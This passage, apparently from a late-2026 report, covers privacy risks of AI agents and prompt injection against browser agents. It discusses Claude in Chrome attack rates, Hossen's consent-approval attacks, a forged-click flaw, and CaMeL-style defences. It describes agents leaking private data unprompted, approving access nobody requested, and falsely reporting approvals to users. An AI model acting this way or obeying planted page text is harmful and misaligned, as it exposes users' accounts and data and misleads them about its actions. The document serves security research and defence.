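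GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 25.68% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.69%, even with instructions to protect privacy. The models did much better when the researchers asked them whether such a disclosure was acceptable. Both models are long out of date, so the rates don't apply to the agents of late 2026. The gap between what models answer and what they do is more likely to persist, because a model working on a task has a reason to include whatever seems useful. Yan's human participants showed a similar gap when they approved access they had earlier said they would never allow.

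OpenAI found that its July 2025 ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases that required it, according to NZ Herald. That figure doesn't measure whether the agent's disclosures were proper. OpenAI also acknowledged in its safety document for the agent that it might mistakenly reveal private data.

Reports about Muse from inside Meta show how hard a leak can be to identify. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about Muse's unwanted behaviour, according to its report in The Straits Times, *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Muse ended a message to one employee about fishing weather with two bank balances, although he had never discussed banking with it. He feared they belonged to someone else. Meta said many of these messages were hallucinations, or text the model had made up, and that it had already dealt with them. Reuters could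 not establish which explanation was true. If the balances were real, no permission setting would have protected their owner, because Meta would have failed to keep its customers' data separate.

### Login codes and password resets in the mailbox

Limiting an agent to reading email does not contain it, because websites use email to verify people's identity. If the agent can use a browser, it could reset the passwords of accounts the user never connected, without permission to send anything. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, gives banking and shopping accounts as examples in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*. His company has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the mechanism is not in dispute.

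One-time codes have the same weakness. A website that asks for a password and then emails a code relies on the two being in different places. An agent that has the saved password and can read the mailbox has both. According to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent*, Instinct texts the user to ask for the code and then types it in, so the user at least learns that a login is under way and can refuse. When the code arrives in a Gmail inbox connected to the agent, the agent could take it without asking. People testing Instinct raised this concern, according to The Geek's *Персональный ИИ-агент Instinct вызвал вопросы к приватности пользователей*.

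Users can get their codes somewhere the agent cannot read, such as an authenticator app. Text messages work less well if the agent can read the phone's notifications.

Makers have begun to offer alternatives to full mailbox access. Instinct can now have its own email address, and users can forward it only the messages a task requires, according to Cadena 3's *Instinct, el asistente de IA viral, ahora cuenta con su propio correo*. To return a product, for example, the user forwards the order confirmation and Instinct writes to the shop. This is close to least privilege, because the user finds the relevant message and Instinct doesn't need access to the whole mailbox. The drawback is that Instinct can also use its address to open new accounts, and the password reset links for those accounts then go to a mailbox it controls.

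The password manager 1Password notifies the user when an agent tries to log in to an existing account. If the user agrees, 1Password fills in the password without showing it to the agent, according to UA.News' *1Password launches platform for AI agents to log in without password access*. The user knows about each login, but the agent can still read what the account contains.

### What the screen gives away

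An agent that works from screenshots sees everything on the screen, and a job of 200 clicks may produce 200 screenshots. A colleague's document left open in the background could appear in every one. The harness can crop or blur the screenshots before sending them to the model, but it first needs a way to identify which parts are irrelevant.

Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she had not knowingly given Muse access to other apps. Signal's encryption protects a message as it travels between devices, but the receiving device has to decrypt the message to display it. Other software on that device may then be able to read it.

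Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, to reproduce what she had seen. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several systems. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from notifications, using a permission granted during setup. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed Meta's connectors, where a user would look to see what Muse could access. The iPhone blocked the same requests.

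The test shows that Muse could read the messages when testers asked it to, but not how often it does so unprompted. Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. That may be literally true, but someone who lets an assistant see notifications probably expects it to announce deliveries rather than follow a private conversation.

An earlier dispute about Muse remains unresolved. In September, Inc. columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including those from Apple's Messages app, without his permission. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that a user would have to turn on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector, according to Boston 25 News. Aten said he had granted neither. The Reuters test suggests that both men could be right, because screenshots and accessibility tools bypass the connector, but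 nobody has shown that Muse used them on Aten's computer.

### What operating systems let people withhold

A phone user can refuse an agent access to notifications, or set Signal to leave names and text out of them. Developers can also protect their apps, though the protection differs from system to system. Android, for example, lets them mark a window as secure, which keeps it out of ordinary screenshots. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants developers to have a consistent way to mark apps as off limits to agents, with operating systems enforcing it. Google and Apple told Reuters they were considering changes to give people more control.

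Since macOS 27, the system by default blocks an app from opening another developer's protected app data, whereas earlier versions asked the user. Users can still allow such access in the settings. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* quotes Apple's release notes on this change. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* describes how the system also protects some programs' data folders that earlier versions left open, including the one where the Firefox browser keeps its profile. A browser profile contains cookies, so this protects open sessions as well as files.

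Full Disk Access, which Apple created mainly for backup software, overrides most of these protections. According to an Apple support document cited in Mynavi News' *Apple、フルディスクアクセスなどMacの権限設定を細分化 AIエージェント普及で* (2026), an app with this permission can read, change, delete and export mail, photos and data from other people's accounts on the same Mac.

On 16 November Apple introduced narrower permissions in a test version of macOS 27.3:

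- A user can limit some apps to chosen folders instead of giving them Full Disk Access.
- Apple split a broad permission called Device Control and Data Access in two. Assistive software uses the part called Accessibility, and automation tools such as agents use "System & App Protection Override".
- For automation tools, the user chooses which apps the tool may control, and whether it must ask each time. International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* gives the example of allowing Mail but not Messages.
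- An indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another through this permission.

The warnings are also blunter. On the new Full Disk Access screen, Apple tells users that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app, according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*. The screen also lists what the app will be able to do, such as view recently deleted photos.

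Ordinary users did not yet have the update when Reuters wrote that it effectively closed the route the news agency's testers had found on the Mac. A third test version followed about two weeks later, and the final version was still to come, according to appgefahren's *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 ist da*. The new procedure also applies only to new requests, so earlier permissions stay in force. People who gave an agent broad access in September will have to find that setting and change it themselves.

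Developers also object that Apple's new version lacks read-only permissions and permissions that expire after a set time, according to the German article *macOS 27.3*. An app that only needs the titles of open windows may have to request permission to record the screen. More warnings don't help much if harmless apps have to show the same ones as dangerous apps, because people learn to click through them.

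Apple's controls also apply only on the Mac. They can keep an agent out of Messages, but they don't affect a mailbox that the user has connected to the agent's cloud computer. They limit what an agent can read but not who it can send that information to, so an agent with access to Mail and one folder can still email the folder's contents to the wrong person.

### The people who never agreed

The Meta employee could change Muse's settings, but her sister could not. Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026) reports that Apple raised this problem in its October notice about Full Disk Access, warning that access to communication apps can compromise the privacy of the people users write to.

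People may show a letter to a spouse or have a secretary open their post without asking the sender. An agent that reads one email to find a booking number does little more than this. But an agent may also copy the whole correspondence to a company that may keep it for years, which a secretary doesn't usually do. Instinct's terms give its maker a perpetual licence to use customers' material for training AI models, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*. In Nissenbaum's framework, the sister's message gains a new recipient and new conditions, and she knows about neither. If she set it to disappear after a day, a copy in the agent's record could outlast it.

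The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, so someone who lets an agent read family email has usually broken no rule. The exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the agent, which needs a legal basis for handling the sister's message. If the company decides what to do with the message, it must in principle also tell her it has it, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An agent's maker could plausibly claim this exception for millions of correspondents. It would have more trouble claiming that it merely acts for the user if it also trains its own models on the messages.

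Regulators have mostly explained how existing duties apply. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they develop or use handle personal data. In February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned people against using OpenClaw on systems with sensitive data. Frith Tweedie, a New Zealand privacy consultant, told the NZ Herald that her country's fines of up to NZ$10,000 do not deter global AI companies.

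### Revoking access and deleting copies

Revoking an agent's access stops it from reading more data but doesn't recover what it has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that an agent given access to a credit card reads the whole transaction history in less than a second, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen.

By then the data may exist in several forms. The harness keeps a record of the conversation, and the maker may keep a searchable copy of the mailbox. The agent may have saved summaries to its long-term memory, and backups may contain all of these. If the maker has used the messages for training, deleting the originals doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

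Some people testing Instinct noticed that it went on summarising their email after they had revoked its access. One said the agent explained that it had stored the messages so it could search them later. New summaries of old messages are hard to explain without some kind of copy. Another tester at first could not delete his Gmail records, though Instinct later added a way to do so. The company had not commented publicly on these reports.

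OpenAI lets users switch off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what either has already received. Users can ask the company to delete personal information, though their rights depend on where they live. Muse lets users delete message history and other information.

Someone who wants to withdraw completely should revoke access before requesting deletion, because an agent that runs in the background might otherwise read the mailbox again. The GDPR also gives correspondents a right to request deletion, but they would first have to know which agents their friends use.

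A deletion request can't take back information that the agent has already passed on. Mac disconnected his accounts, but the executives who read the Slack post during those two hours still know what was in the accounts.

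## Claude in Chrome: how often hidden instructions take over a browser agent

The agents used by Matt Robb, Summer Yue and Shane Mac went wrong without an attack. But a browser agent also reads web pages, emails and shared documents written by people who may want to misuse it. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read, which requires no access to the user's computer or passwords.

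Since August 2025, Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser extension, Claude in Chrome. An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. The published rate fell from 23.6% to less than 0.1% in just over a year, but Anthropic changed both the extension and its tests during that time.

### Why a web page can give an agent orders

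The user's request and the web page reach the model in one stream of text. The harness can label the page as outside content, but the model processes the label as more text. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them along with the programmer's own. Programmers learned to send commands and form entries separately, so that the database never treats an entry as a command. That separation doesn't work for an agent, because it has to act on what it reads. If a restaurant's confirmation email includes instructions to change a booking by entering its number on a certain page, the agent should follow them. A hostile email can look the same, and the agent often can't tell what the sender intends.

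Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider this a lasting obstacle, according to Hossen's summary of their analysis in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026). Using Nissenbaum's concept of contextual integrity, they argue that an attacker can invent circumstances that make a forbidden flow of information look proper. Norms strict enough to always prevent this would also block flows that users want.

### The August 2025 pilot

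Before a trial with 1,000 subscribers, Anthropic ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports that 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without safeguards. In one successful attack, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for security reasons. Claude read it while going through the inbox and deleted the user's emails without asking. Yue's agent also deleted her emails, but apparently because it had lost an instruction, not because of an attack.

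With the new safeguards, Claude recognised that email as probable phishing and left the inbox alone. The overall success rate of attacks fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as invisible form fields and text hidden in a tab's title, it fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic had worked on defences against these particular attacks, so this result is weak evidence about attacks it had not thought of.

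Anthropic ran all these tests in an "autonomous mode" that skips most requests for approval. In the pilot's normal mode, users would have had a chance to stop some of the attacks. The programmer Willison (2025) still called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate". He found it hard to see how releasing such agents could be a good idea without fully reliable protection.

### What each safeguard does

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for good behaviour, to train Claude to resist injections. Anthropic puts hostile instructions into simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them, even when they sound urgent or official. This training makes refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the model may do worse on attacks that don't resemble its training examples.

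Classifiers are models that examine text or actions separately from the agent. One classifier scans outside content for planted commands, including those in hidden text, altered images and misleading buttons. When it detects an attack, the product steers what Claude does next. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, by November 2026 another classifier checked each action before it ran and, if the action looked risky, blocked it or asked the user about it.

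This second check can see the latest screenshot, unlike the automated reviewer in Claude Code, which never sees web pages. The check probably needs the screenshot to judge a click, but the screenshot may also contain the text that deceived the agent.

Site permissions limit where the agent can go. Users can grant or withdraw access to individual websites, and a company can restrict its employees' agents to a list of approved ones. This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Its weakness is that trusted websites also carry text written by strangers. Anyone can send an email to a Gmail address or write a review on a shopping site.

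In the pilot, Claude in Chrome asked users for confirmation before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. A confirmation helps only if the product recognises the action as risky and the user reads the question. In Anthropic's own experiment with Claude Code, people refused few dangerous commands.

Anthropic has relaxed some of these limits since the pilot. In August 2025 it blocked Claude from financial websites, but by November 2026 Claude could visit them after asking permission. The default in the extension's newer side panel had also become "Automatically approve", in which Claude screens its own actions and stops only when something needs the user's decision. Users can choose to approve every action themselves instead. So while the measured attack rate fell, Claude gained access to more valuable sites and users reviewed fewer of its actions.

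### November 2025: an attacker that adapts

Anthropic's next figures come from an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. It made 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The original safeguards are those in place when the pilot launched.

| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
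| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards made more difference than a better model. Sonnet 4, the oldest of the four models, resisted attacks much better with them than Opus 4.5 did without safeguards. The original safeguards lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 by only a twentieth, whereas in August they had roughly halved the success rate of a fixed set of attacks. They may have worked less well against an attacker that could try something else after each failure, though the models and attacks also differed between the two tests.

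The 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. The share of environments in which at least one of the 100 attempts got through would normally be higher. The security firm Gray Swan counted the second way, and Opus 4.5 did far worse in its test. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some rivals reached 92%. Both tests allowed 100 attempts, but they also differed in their attacks and safeguards, so neither the 1.4% nor the 63% can be calculated from the other.

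### The figures from 2026

Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment but was much more vulnerable when it operated a desktop through the screen, according to VentureBeat. On the desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

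Later models did much better in Anthropic's tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, reports that in computer use, a single attack attempt succeeded about 0.4% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 17.8% to 20.0% against Opus 4.6. In the browser test, one attack in 148 succeeded without safeguards.

Opus 5's largest improvement in agent safety over Opus 4.8 was in resisting prompt injections, according to Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for the model. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test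 included, but warns that the newer model is more likely to follow malicious instructions in some situations.

| Date and model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, pilot | 123 fixed browser cases, with safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Adaptive browser attacker, improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | Screen-based system, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
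| Spring 2026, Mythos Preview | Browser, no safeguards | 0.68% |
| July 2026, Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| November 2026 help page, Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's internal browser tests, current safeguards | Under 0.08% |

These numbers do not form a single series. The 17.8% in February was measured on a different kind of system and without safeguards, so the rise does not show that Opus 4.6 was worse than its predecessor in a browser. The 1.4% and the 0.08% may be the most comparable pair. Anthropic describes both tests as combining techniques known to be effective, but doesn't state on the help page how many attempts it made or whether the attacks stayed the same between tests.

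If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate against Opus 5 could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. One success in 148 against Mythos Preview and none in 129 against Opus 5 are therefore too close to show that Opus 5 is safer. Real attackers also don't pick attacks at random, and Anthropic observes that human security researchers still outperform automated systems at finding creative ones.

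### From an attack rate to a user's risk

A low rate can add up over many encounters. If each hostile page has probability *p* of taking over the agent, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* encounters is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At a 1.4% attack success rate, the agent has a 98.6% chance of resisting one attack. Its chance of resisting 50 in a row is 0.986 to the 50th power, or about 49%, which leaves about a 51% chance that at least one succeeds.

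| Success rate per attack | 10 encounters | 50 encounters | 500 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 70% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 51% | Over 99% |
| 0.08% | 1% | 4% | 33% |

The calculation illustrates how risk accumulates, but it doesn't predict what will happen to a particular user. It assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently, which is rarely true of software. Suppose instead that 14 of every 1,000 different attacks always work and the rest never do, so the average success rate is still 1.4%. A user who meets 50 attacks chosen at random still has about a 51% chance that at least one works, but a user who meets the same randomly chosen attack 50 times has only a 1.4% chance, because that attack works either every time or never.

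In Gray Swan's tests of Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 99% of the time. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, apparently because every attempt failed on some targets.

The attacker in Anthropic's test knows effective techniques and gets 100 tries, while someone who plants text on a web page may never learn whether an agent followed it. But real attackers can invent techniques that the test lacks, and they can practise on their own copy of a product before targeting anyone else.

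The largest unknown is how many attacks an agent encounters. The 50 in the calculation are attacks, and most web pages contain none. An agent that visits a few familiar sites may go a year without encountering one, but if an agent reads all incoming email, any attacker who has the address can send it one.

### *The Agent Clicks Approve*

Prompt injection can give an attacker lasting access to an account if the agent approves an outside app on the service's consent screen. Md Imran Hossen, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, tested whether text on an unrelated page could get an agent to approve such an app.

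Researchers had already demonstrated a similar attack on a real product, Perplexity's AI browser Comet. The browser maker Brave disclosed it in August 2025, as Hossen recounts. The user asked the agent only to summarise a public page, but a comment on that page got it to fetch a one-time password from the user's mailbox and post it in reply.

Hossen built his own test websites and ran the agents in June 2026. The agents used the open-source framework browser-use, with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, and received each page as text. Their instructions did not mention security. The attacker could write on one page the agent would read, but could not change the user's task, the model or the browser.

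In one scenario, the user asks the agent to summarize a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page describes an access request on another website as blocking the work, although nobody asked the agent to approve anything. In the other scenario, the user asks the agent to complete the setup tasks listed in a guide. The guide supplies a webhook address, which belongs to the attacker and would receive the account's future billing events.

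The attack succeeded in all 73 runs without a defence: the agents gave approval in 53 and registered a webhook in 20. When Hossen gave the agents the same tasks with a harmless note, they sent neither kind of request in any of 92 runs, so the planted text clearly caused these actions. The consent screen displayed an access code containing the word "privileged", but the agents approved the request and reported it to the user as progress.

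The approvals were clearly overreach, because the user had asked only for a summary. The webhook is more debatable, because a user who asks for every task in a guide has arguably let the guide supply the details. Hossen counts registering the webhook as unauthorised because the user never named the address. Few users would want their billing data sent to a stranger, but many would expect an agent to copy a legitimate address from the same guide.

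Haiku 4.5 accounts for 55 of the 73 runs, and it failed in all of them. In Anthropic's November test, only 12.0% of attacks succeeded against the same model without safeguards. Hossen repeated one direct, visible note in each scenario, while Anthropic averaged over many attacks. His notes also contained no instruction to disregard the task, so they gave a model trained to spot suspicious commands fewer signs of an attack. In a side experiment, Haiku followed a less direct note in small print in four of ten runs. OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 followed the direct note in four of ten runs and the less direct one in none. Hossen's 100% failure rate therefore applies to particular notes and models, and his agents had none of the classifiers that protect users of Claude in Chrome.

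### Telling the model the rule, or checking it at the service

Hossen then added a clear policy to Haiku's instructions that only the user's task could authorise an approval and that text on web pages was untrusted. Seven of ten attacks still succeeded, and the agent failed to complete one of ten approvals that the user had requested.

The same policy had seemed much stronger on another version of the test pages, where it let one attack in ten through. Those pages marked the planted note as untrusted in their code and used standard consent-screen terms. The model may have relied on these clues, which a real attacker would not provide. Ten runs give only rough estimates, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.3% to 45% for the labelled pages and 35% to 93% for the others). But a developer who tested only on the labelled pages could easily have released a defence that fails elsewhere.

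Hossen's alternative, which he calls the authority envelope gate, moves the decision from the model to the service that grants the access:

1. Before the agent opens any page, a program extracts from the user's task what it authorises: a named app and account, or a named web address. For a request to summarise something, this list is empty.
2. The service receives the list through a channel that web pages cannot write to.
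3. When the agent submits an approval, the service compares the app and account with the list. It rejects anything that doesn't match.

With the gate in place, the agents still tried to carry out the attacker's request in all 70 runs. They often tried again after a rejection, sending 103 requests in total. The service rejected all of them but allowed all 73 approvals and registrations that the user's task had named.

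The gate was bound to block every attack, since the list was empty each time and the service had no other way to grant access. The model rarely stopped the attack on its own, which is the more informative finding. Hossen also gave the agents a task that specified one account and a page that specified another. Haiku submitted the wrong account in all five of its runs, and the gate rejected each submission. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and submitted nothing.

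The extraction program would be the hard part in practice. Hossen's recognises only two fixed ways of phrasing a task, but real users phrase requests in many ways. A mistake would either block something the user wanted or let through something they didn't. Users would also have to name the web address instead of pointing the agent to a guide. An ordinary website would need a way to detect that an agent is acting and to receive the list. A company that runs agents on its own applications could arrange this now, but a personal assistant that visits thousands of unrelated sites could not.

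In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the gate blocked, the agent's final answer still told the user to approve the access request as a next step. Two other answers wrongly stated that the access had been approved. A user who trusts the assistant might then approve the request themselves, and there would be no reason for the service to block it. Hossen recommends that products show users the service's decision directly, separately from the agent's summary.

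### A forged click in Claude in Chrome

An attacker may not need to deceive the model. In July 2026, the security firm Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Claude in Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Claude in Chrome offered nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked. It did not check whether a person had made the click, so another extension could forge one with six lines of code.

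Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, rising to critical for people who had switched on "Act without asking", because the agent would then read their data silently. The attack is harder to carry out than one sent by email, because the user must first install the hostile extension. But training Claude to distrust web pages doesn't stop a forged click, since the request seems to come from the user. Browsers let programs distinguish a person's click from one a script generates, so an ordinary check could block this attack. Anthropic's attack success rates measure how well the agent resists hostile text, so they would not have revealed the flaw.

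### Whether a small failure rate is acceptable

Anthropic presents its figures as progress, not a solution. In November 2025 it wrote that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune to prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledged the following month that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The same article's headline suggests that Opus 5 may have solved it for browsers, but 129 scenarios can't establish that.

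Willison's objection to the 11.2% still applies at much lower rates, because attackers choose their methods. An average over many attacks measures the risk from someone who picks one at random, but an attacker who finds one that works can send it to everyone who uses the same product. Even at 0.08%, a million hostile emails would take over an agent 800 times on average, and sending a million emails is cheap.

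Lower attack success rates make attacks harder and protect users from attackers who only copy known techniques. The developers can also fairly reply that no security measure is perfect, since spam filters miss messages and people fall for phishing without an agent involved. But when a spam filter misses a message, a person still has to decide whether to believe it, whereas an agent may act on the message before anyone has seen it.

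The acceptable rate therefore depends on what the agent can reach. A 0.08% risk is trivial when the agent is searching for restaurants, but may not be when it has access to a savings account. In November 2026, Anthropic still urged people not to let Claude in Chrome manage financial accounts, medical information or legal documents, and suggested using a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to sensitive accounts.

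## CaMeL for computer use: designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

Better training and classifiers have made prompt injection less likely to succeed, and developers can also limit the damage when it does. Several recent designs assume that hostile text will sometimes deceive the model. They restrict what the model can see, what it can do with what it has read, or what can leave the computer it runs on.

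CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is an influential design from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it because it uses established security engineering instead of another AI model that looks for attacks. He also had a personal reason to like it, since CaMeL builds on a design he proposed in 2023.

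### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

In a typical agent, one model reads everything and chooses every action, so a hostile email can influence any later step. CaMeL divides the work between two models and an ordinary program.

1. The planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools. It never sees emails, documents or web pages. It writes the whole plan in advance, as a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
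2. An interpreter, which is ordinary program code, runs the plan line by line.
3. When a step requires understanding an email or document, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model. The reading model has no tools, and its answer must have the form that the plan specifies, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may receive it. A value derived from another value inherits its labels.
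5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a set of rules. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

Computer scientists call step 4 information-flow tracking. It gives CaMeL a protection that the separation of the two models doesn't provide.

### An invoice with a new account number

Suppose a user says, "Pay the invoice that Harbour Plumbing emailed me". The planning model might write a plan that finds the newest invoice from the company, gets the amount and account number from the reading model, and pays that amount to that account.

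An attacker sends a fake invoice in the company's name, with hidden instructions for the agent to forward the user's bank statements. The instructions may deceive the model that reads the invoice, but that model can't send anything, and the plan has no step that forwards statements.

A subtler invoice states that the company has changed banks and gives the attacker's account number, without containing any commands. The reading model returns that number, as the plan requires, and carrying out the plan unchanged would then pay the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this flaw in Willison's 2023 design, which separated the two models but did not track where values came from.

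CaMeL's labels can prevent the payment. The user might have a rule that account numbers must come from the user or from a list of saved payees:

| Value | Source | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of $480 | The email | Accepts it up to a limit the user has set |
| Account number on the invoice | The email | Stops the payment and asks the user |
| Account number saved for Harbour Plumbing | The user's own list | Allows the payment |

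The interpreter can also show the user a more informative prompt than "Allow this payment?", such as one stating that the account number came from an email and isn't on the saved list.

A safer plan would take the account number from the list and use the email only for the amount. The attacker could still change $480 to $4,800, so the amount needs its own limit. If the plumber has changed banks, the rule delays a legitimate payment until the user has checked with the company. A user paying a plumber for the first time has no saved number to compare, so the decision goes back to them.

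### Tasks and rules that cause trouble

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both the burden of writing and updating these rules and the danger of consent fatigue. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, so makers would probably have to supply good defaults.

Some tasks don't fit the design at all. When a user asks an agent to complete the setup tasks in a guide, as in one of Hossen's tests, the planning model can't write the steps without reading the guide, which would expose it to anything an attacker had written there.

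*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a review of the design for business use, also criticises the choice of Python. Even the restricted version has features that make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow, so the review recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that must end. But the review considers CaMeL a useful addition to a sandbox. A sandbox that permits email can't stop an agent from sending private data in a plausible-looking message, while CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from.

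Separating planning from reading can also protect privacy. The planning model needs to be powerful but receives only the user's request, so it can run in the cloud. Reading is easier, so a smaller model on the user's own device could do it without sending private emails to the planning model's provider.

### Planning clicks without seeing the screen

Paying through a connector takes one tool call with an account number and an amount. On a screen, the same payment takes a series of clicks, and the right place to click depends on what the screen shows. The browser may be closed, the bank may have logged the user out, or a cookie banner may cover the button. An ordinary agent handles this by checking a new screenshot before each step, but CaMeL's planning model must not see any screenshots.

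Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that the planning model can often predict the possible situations well enough to write a branch for each one. Their plans repeat a pattern they call observe, verify, act. For a task such as finding this month's weather forecast for Manchester, it works roughly like this:

1. The reading model describes the current screen.
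2. A model compares the description with a guess in the plan, such as "a weather website is open", and returns a short verdict. The interpreter uses the verdict to choose a branch.
3. The reading model finds the coordinates of the search field. The interpreter clicks there and checks whether the screen has changed. If it hasn't, the plan tries another description of the field.

These plans are long, averaging 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and five tool calls in CaMeL plans for tasks that use connectors. About half of the steps are fallbacks that never run. The planning model also gets standard advice on common obstacles such as cookie banners. The system solved 35 of 60 test tasks in up to three attempts with this advice and the verification steps, but only 11 without them.

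Text on the screen can't add a step to the finished plan, the guarantee Foerster and colleagues wanted to preserve. But they left out CaMeL's rules on where values come from, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to. So their version would not detect the changed account number on the plumber's invoice.

### What the separation costs in completed tasks

Foerster's team tested the design on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. With a limit of 15 steps, an ordinary agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the 339 tasks that a program could check. With Claude as the reading model, the new design solved 62 of those 109 (57%) in at least one of five attempts.

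On the first attempt it solved only 31, or 28%. This figure is closer to what a user would experience, because choosing the best of five attempts requires someone to recognise the successful one, and users would not want an agent to repeat actions such as payments.

The paper also reports that a small open model, UI-TARS, did up to 19% better with the separation than without it. In that comparison, the new design had up to three attempts and the ordinary agent had one. With one attempt each, the new design solved 51 tasks and the ordinary agent solved 60.

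Task performance depends heavily on the planning model. In a smaller test with nine planning models, GPT-5 solved 12 of 17 tasks in up to five attempts, while the weakest two solved four. The loss in task performance may therefore shrink as models get better at planning. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. An alternative that calls the planning model again at each step did about as well but used 29.6 times as many.

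### Fake cookie banners and altered advertisements

An attacker can't add steps to the plan but can influence which of its branches runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most plans for the web include a check for a cookie banner and a click to dismiss it, so the researchers placed a fake banner inside an advertisement. The reading model identified it as a real one, and the agent's click opened a website under the attacker's control.

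Another attack altered the pixels of an advertisement on a medical website. The user wanted the site's database of natural products, but the reading model chose a particular drug's page and gave a plausible reason. A drug company could use this trick to attract agents to its products.

The researchers tried two additional checks. The first compared the reading model's answer with the page's underlying structure. It caught six of ten fake banners and wrongly stopped four of 17 harmless tasks. The second added a different model to examine the screenshot, and it caught five of the banners and wrongly stopped three of the tasks. The altered pixels got past even the second, stronger check, which raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

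The remaining attacks are much more limited than ordinary prompt injection. One false answer is enough to send the agent to the wrong website. To divert money, an attacker must produce at least two false answers that fit together, one for the recipient and one for the button that confirms the payment. The user's task must also already include a payment, such as paying an invoice, so someone who asks the agent to find a weather forecast is safe from this attack.

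### Showing the planner only the trusted parts of the screen

A planning model that can't see the screen has to guess a great deal. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) describe SA-CUA, a system that hides everything an outsider could have changed in a screenshot before showing it to the planning model. The model can then choose each step after looking at the screen, as an ordinary agent does.

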